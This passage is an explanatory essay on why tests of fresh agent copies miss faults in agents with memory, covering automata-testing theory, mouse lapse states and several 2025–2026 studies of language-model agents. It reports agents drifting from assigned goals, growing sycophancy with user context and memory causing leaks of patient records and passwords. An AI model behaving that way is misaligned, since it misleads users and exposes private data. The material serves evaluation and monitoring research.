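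Gustafsson acknowledges that without some limit on how finely one may divide outcomes, the axioms would allow any sequence of choices. The proposed limit is to treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them. A mother can rationally care whether a child won a treat fairly, but an agent cannot rationally care about being money-pumped for its own sake. The axioms can then rule out some sequences of choices, but only given a judgement about what it is rational to care about. Gustafsson accepts that this departs from a purely formal theory.

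One reply to the LessWrong question about memory suggests a more practical limit. People use preference orderings to describe how a system achieves things in the world, so outcomes in the world are the natural things to rank. This suits an agent that books trade fairs. Watching it accept the two swaps in separate runs is enough to refute the claim that it maximises utility, if its utility depends only on the final booking. But if its utility may depend on everything it has seen and done, no behaviour can refute the claim until someone specifies which histories count as the same.

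## How far can tests show what an agent with hidden state will do?

A tester can check a deterministic memoryless policy completely by trying each possible input once, in any order. If a memoryless version of the mail agent could receive 1,000 different messages, 1,000 trials would show everything it would ever do. If the policy is random, the tester has to repeat each trial but can pool the results, because no trial affects the next. After 300 trials of the same input without a mistake, the tester can be 95% confident that the policy makes mistakes on that input less than 1% of the time.

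Trials like these can miss faults in an agent with internal state. Suppose the firm starts 1,000 fresh copies of the mail agent and asks each one for an invoice once. Every copy sends the invoice. A faulty version that never records the invoice as sent would pass too, because the fault shows only when a second request arrives. The tester has to try sequences of messages, and with just two kinds of message there are over a million sequences of length 20.

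### Moore's theorem

In 1956, Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a machine just by sending it inputs and watching its outputs. He proved that after any finite experiment, some different machine remains that would have given the same results. If the longest run in the experiment has $L$ inputs, one such machine copies the original but also counts its inputs, and starts behaving differently at input $L+1$.

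Tests with runs of up to 1,000 messages could miss a rule that makes a mail agent send every invoice twice from message 1,001. The agent would need only ten extra bits to count the messages. Nobody would write that rule on purpose, but some ordinary faults also appear only after a long run. For example, a log eventually fills its disk, or a conversation outgrows the context window and the harness has to shorten it for the first time.

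### Complete tests when the number of states is limited

A tester who knows the maximum number of states can do much better. Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, compare a specification, which describes the correct machine in full, with an implementation that the tester can observe only from outside. If the implementation has no more states than the specification needs, it can be wrong in only two ways: it gives a wrong output at some step, or it moves to a wrong next state. Vasilevskii proved that tests of moderate length can then find every fault, and Chow gave a method for constructing them if the machine has a reliable reset. For each transition in the specification, the tester does the following:

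1. Reset the machine.
2. Send inputs that should bring it to the state where the transition starts.
3. Send the input for that transition and check the output.
4. Send further inputs whose outputs reveal which state the machine has reached.

The mail agent needs two states for each order, "not sent" and "sent". Suppose it receives two kinds of message, requests and others. A further request reveals its state, because the agent should send the invoice in one state and do nothing in the other. Chow's method then needs only three runs:

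| Messages after a reset | Correct actions |
|---|---|
| other, request | none, send |
| request, request, request | send, none, none |
| request, other, request | send, none, none |

If an agent has at most two states and passes these runs, it will handle every sequence of messages correctly, however long. For a machine with $n$ states and $p$ possible inputs, the total length of the tests grows at most in proportion to $pn^3$, and some machines need tests of that total length.

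The number of tests needed rises steeply if the implementation might have more states than the specification. Simão, Petrenko and Yevtushenko (2009), in *Generating Reduced Tests for FSMs with Extra States*, point out that complete tests for a finite-state machine (FSM) must then include every input sequence of a length set by the number of extra states. This is because extra states can work like a combination lock. With $k$ of them, a faulty mail agent could behave correctly unless it received one particular sequence of $k+1$ messages after sending the invoice. Each right message would move it one state further, and any wrong message would return it to normal. Only that sequence exposes the fault, so the tester has to try every sequence of that length.

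For the mail agent, Chow's method takes $3 \times 2^k$ runs:

| Extra states allowed | Runs | Time at one run per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 seconds |
| 10 | 3,072 | 51 minutes |
| 20 | 3.1 million | 36 days |
| 30 | 3.2 billion | 102 years |

The last row allows 32 states in total, which is five bits of memory, and a language-model agent's notes hold far more. Planning the test sequences better helps only a little. *On reducing test length for FSMs with extra states* (2011) presents a way of arranging them that shortened tests by up to 40% in experiments. But each extra state doubles the number of runs for the mail agent, so allowing one more state would cancel that reduction.

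### What resets and inspection add

A reliable reset lets the tester start every run from a known state. Without one, a complete test can still be fairly short if the machine has a short "distinguishing sequence", a series of inputs to which every state responds differently. For machines in general, the only efficient methods that Lee and Yannakakis report are randomised, and they produce longer tests that are complete with high probability but not certainty. *Using a Minimal Number of Resets when Testing* notes two drawbacks of resets: each one may require human intervention, and splitting a long test into short runs can reduce the chance of finding faults that involve extra states. For example, runs of ten messages cannot expose a fault that starts at message 1,001.

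Reading the state directly saves far more work. Lee and Yannakakis use the term "status message" for an input that makes a machine report its current state. Their example is a machine with three states and two inputs, $a$ and $b$. The sequence $ababab$ uses each of its six transitions once. By sending a status message before and after each input in the sequence, the tester can check the whole machine with 13 inputs in total. If the status message might be faulty, 16 are enough, because sending it twice in a row in each state shows whether it works.

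A software agent's memory files can serve as a partial status message. After the first request, a tester can read the mail agent's list to see whether it contains order 118, without sending a second request. This works only if the list contains everything that affects the agent's behaviour. If the program also keeps a counter somewhere else, the list looks the same at message 10 and message 1,001. Even a complete copy of a language-model agent's notes doesn't show what the model will do with them, so the tester still has to run the model from that state.

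The theorems also assume that the machine is deterministic and doesn't change during the test. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the tester has to repeat each sequence many times. If the provider updates the model during testing, the results come from two different agents.

### When switching looks like noise

People often fit a memoryless model to an agent without checking whether it has hidden state, as psychologists did for decades with animals. In perception experiments, animals sometimes give a wrong answer even when the right one is obvious. These errors, called lapses, can occur on 10–20% of trials in rodents. The classic model assumes that on each trial the animal has a fixed probability of ignoring what it sees and guessing, regardless of what it did on the trial before.

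*Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making* (Ashwood, Roy and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of this model on 37 mice. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse earned water if it turned a wheel to indicate the correct side. The researchers fitted a model with hidden states that can last for many trials, each with its own rule for choosing a side. With three states, it predicted new choices better than the coin-toss model for every mouse.

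In one state, called "engaged", the mouse mostly followed the picture. In the other two, it favoured the left or the right. One mouse was correct on 80% of trials overall, but on 90% when engaged and about 60% when biased. The median mouse stayed engaged for 24 trials at a time and in each biased state for 12 or 13. Under the coin-toss model, a 20% lapse rate would give runs of lapses averaging 1.25 trials.

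Researchers usually plot the animal's choices against the strength of the picture, but that graph could not have revealed this. Ashwood and colleagues built a three-state model whose graph is indistinguishable from that of the coin-toss model. The difference is in the order of the trials, which the graph leaves out.

The states are inferred from behaviour, and models with four or five states fitted slightly better, so three isn't necessarily the true number. But response times, which the model didn't use, differed between the engaged and biased states in all 37 mice. In *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021) argue that rats lapse because they are trying out uncertain options. They found that changing the reward for one action changed only the lapses associated with that action. Ashwood and colleagues mention exploration as one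 possible reason for the states they found, so the two accounts may be compatible, and neither treats lapses as noise unrelated to the animal's decisions.

Hidden states can also make the start of a run unrepresentative. Mice in a second group, which did a different task, typically began a session in a biased state and were unlikely to become engaged in the first 50 trials. Testing them only in fresh sessions of 50 trials would have underestimated how well they could perform.

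Clustered errors matter to a firm that relies on an agent, even when the average error rate is correct. Suppose an agent does ten tasks a day and fails 10% of them on average. If the failures are independent, it fails five or more tasks on about one day in 600. Now suppose it spends one day in five in a bad state in which it fails half its tasks, and never fails otherwise. Its average is still 10%, but it fails five or more tasks on about one day in eight.

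### Wrong conclusions about preferences

An average can also suggest a preference that the agent never acts on. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had language models manage a simulated investment fund. In one test, they instructed the agent to maximise profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the instructions so that its goal for the next ten steps was to minimise emissions. In almost every run, the agent followed one goal or the other completely, so the researchers reported the number of runs in which it adopted the new goal.

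Suppose an agent adopted the new goal in half its runs. An observer who pooled all its choices would conclude that it was indifferent between profit and emissions. A memoryless model fitted to the pooled data would predict that the agent chooses profit at all ten steps in about one run in 1,000, when it does so in half its runs and never produces a balanced fund.

Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while GPT and Gemini models switched to the new one at once. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering usually switched too. Someone who saw only the last ten steps might have concluded that Qwen3 prefers profit, although it had spent the first 15 steps following instructions to pursue profit.

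### The same agent with and without accumulated memory

Comparing an agent's behaviour early and late in its working life doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because its work may have changed too. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent with and without memory on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, an energy company, dating from the period before its collapse in 2001. The running total of unsafe replies rose in both cases. A running total can't fall, and the emails became more numerous and more sensitive over that period.

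Researchers tested how an agent's memory affects the safety of its answers by asking it the same 40 questions after every 200 interactions. Each time, they first reset the agent and replayed its history to rebuild its memory. The agent couldn't save anything from the questions, so earlier ones didn't affect later ones. The same model also answered each question without memory. The researchers blamed memory for an unsafe answer only if the answer without memory was safe and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved. In one of their examples, an office assistant at a medical practice answers a question from one diabetic patient with details from another's records, even though nobody has attacked the agent or given it false information.

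On two simulated streams of about 4,000 interactions each, the rate of such answers rose as memory grew, reaching 30–50% for several systems that keep records for a long time and search them widely. The rate stayed flat, mostly between 10% and 20%, for a system that favours recent messages. Most of the rise remained after the interactions were shuffled, so what the agent had stored mattered more than the order in which it arrived, except in a tree-structured memory, where shuffling lowered the rate substantially.

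These percentages don't show how often such errors happen in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions on which at least one system had failed in a pilot. Randomly chosen questions showed the same trend at lower rates. The measure also ignores any unsafe answers that memory prevented, but total violations were still higher with memory than without.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues found a similar pattern on two platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw, whose agents can use a developer's files, command line and passwords. They filled the agents' memory with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated notes, then gave the agents 20 ordinary programming tasks. In all seven combinations of model and platform, more notes led to more exposed passwords. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 10% on OpenClaw but reached 30% on SecLaw. The individual figures are rough because there were only 20 tasks, but an agent tested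 with an empty memory would have looked safer than it was after weeks of use.

### Agreement with users

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations between 38 students and a chatbot, with an average of 90 queries each. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from an online forum whose readers had judged that the person asking was in the wrong. Each prompt ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

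Each model answered without any context, with a student's full conversations, and with a short profile drawn from those conversations. The changes are estimates in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversations | Change with a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
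| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. A test with the full history in the prompt would therefore be weak evidence of how the same assistant behaves once its harness has replaced the history with a profile. The profile may not be the only cause, because it came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the context.

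Some of the change had nothing to do with the user. When the researchers supplied unrelated, computer-generated conversations of the same length, sycophantic replies rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A long prompt can apparently make a model more agreeable even without information about the user. The results depend on another language model's classifications of the replies, which matched the human annotators' majority judgment 81.5% of the time.

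The results for GPT 5.1 show that an effect of memory on one model may not carry over to another. The lack of a significant change doesn't mean that GPT 5.1 behaved well, since it failed to suggest any fault in 41% of its replies without context.

### Goals in long runs

An agent may also gradually abandon its assigned goal during a long job, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, introduced a simulated investment fund to measure it. The agent is told to pursue either profit or low emissions, while news articles and client emails press it to pursue the other. A drift score of 0 means the agent invests as well for its goal as it does without pressure, and 1 is the maximum drift.

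The four models tested, all from 2024, drifted to some degree. When the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. More forceful instructions reduced drift for every model. With them, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

Newer models drifted much less in Menon and colleagues' version of the test, which explicitly told them to pursue profit. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed almost no drift over 30 steps. That test alone would suggest that drift was no longer a problem.

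The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini manage the fund for 30 steps, during which it drifted from its goal, before a newer model took over with the whole record in its prompt. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but pursued it imperfectly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal.

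These models would probably not have produced such a record themselves, so a test that always starts from the beginning would have missed the weakness. The weakness could matter when a firm upgrades its model halfway through a job, or when one agent hands unfinished work to another.

The size of the effect depends on the task and the instructions. When Menon and colleagues used a similar takeover in a simulated emergency department, where the agent had to order a queue of patients, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift. In the investment task, GPT-5-mini returned fully to its goal only if the instructions explicitly told it to use the entire budget, including shares it already held. Some of the drift score may therefore reflect uncertainty about what the instructions require.

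### Task reliability

Memory can improve one ability and damage another. Wang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3.2 given the history in its prompt to the same model using various memory systems. One system, Mem0, raised the model's score on a test of recalling long conversations from 32% to 52%. On questions about facts that had changed, it lowered the score from 65% to 49%. All nine memory systems in this comparison lowered that score. The systems are apparently better at finding records than at identifying which of two conflicting records is current.

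Memory helps more when a job spans several sessions. Du cites an experiment called MemoryArena, in which agents with active memory completed over 80% of such jobs, while agents that relied on a long prompt alone completed about 45%. A firm that tested only single sessions would miss both this benefit and the errors that appear when memory accumulates.

### What a test on fresh copies supports

Tests on fresh copies of an agent can show how it behaves from its starting state, with inputs like those tested, over runs no longer than those tested. If the firm fully resets the agent after every job, these tests can cover its entire working life. If the agent keeps its memory, the tester also needs to start some tests from copies of the memory the agent has built up in real use, and those copies must represent the customers and periods that matter.

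Timing also matters, because an agent tested too early may not have stored anything yet. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compares full chat history with three memory systems. Its testers submit a conversation and wait for the system to finish extracting memories from it before retrieving them.

### What to log for a replay

When an agent makes a serious mistake, its engineers may want to return it to the state it was in just before. The simplest way is to restore a full copy of that state. If they have only an older copy, they also need a record of everything that happened since:

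- the versions and settings of the model, the harness and the tools
- every message and tool result, in order and with its time
- every text the model produced, including summaries and any reasoning the harness kept
- every search of the memory and what it returned
- every change to the memory, including changes made by people or other programs

The log has to include the model's text because running the model again may produce different words. If the model writes a different summary on Monday, the agent may act differently for the rest of the week. The log also has to include tool results because a web page or a stock price may have changed. During the replay, the engineers feed in the recorded texts and results instead of generating new ones. Once they have rebuilt the state, they can run the model from that point many times and measure how often the mistake occurs. The firm may be unable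 to do this if the provider keeps some of the state on its own servers or has since retired the model.

A record of what the agent retrieved can also help catch mistakes in advance. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks the question and the retrieved records before the model answers. It caught 97% of the violations caused by memory in the medical scenario and 98% in one set in a university registrar's office. Its overall scores imply that roughly half of its warnings were false alarms. A firm could respond to a warning by removing the suspect records or answering without memory.

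*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends explicit controls on how an agent writes, keeps, retrieves and deletes memories, because one interaction can affect its behaviour long after the original context is gone. This delay also affects how long the firm should keep its logs. Suppose the mail agent writes a wrong note about a customer in March and acts on it in June. If the firm deletes logs after 30 days, the engineers can restore the agent's memory from June and confirm that the note caused the error, but they can't find out why the agent wrote it.
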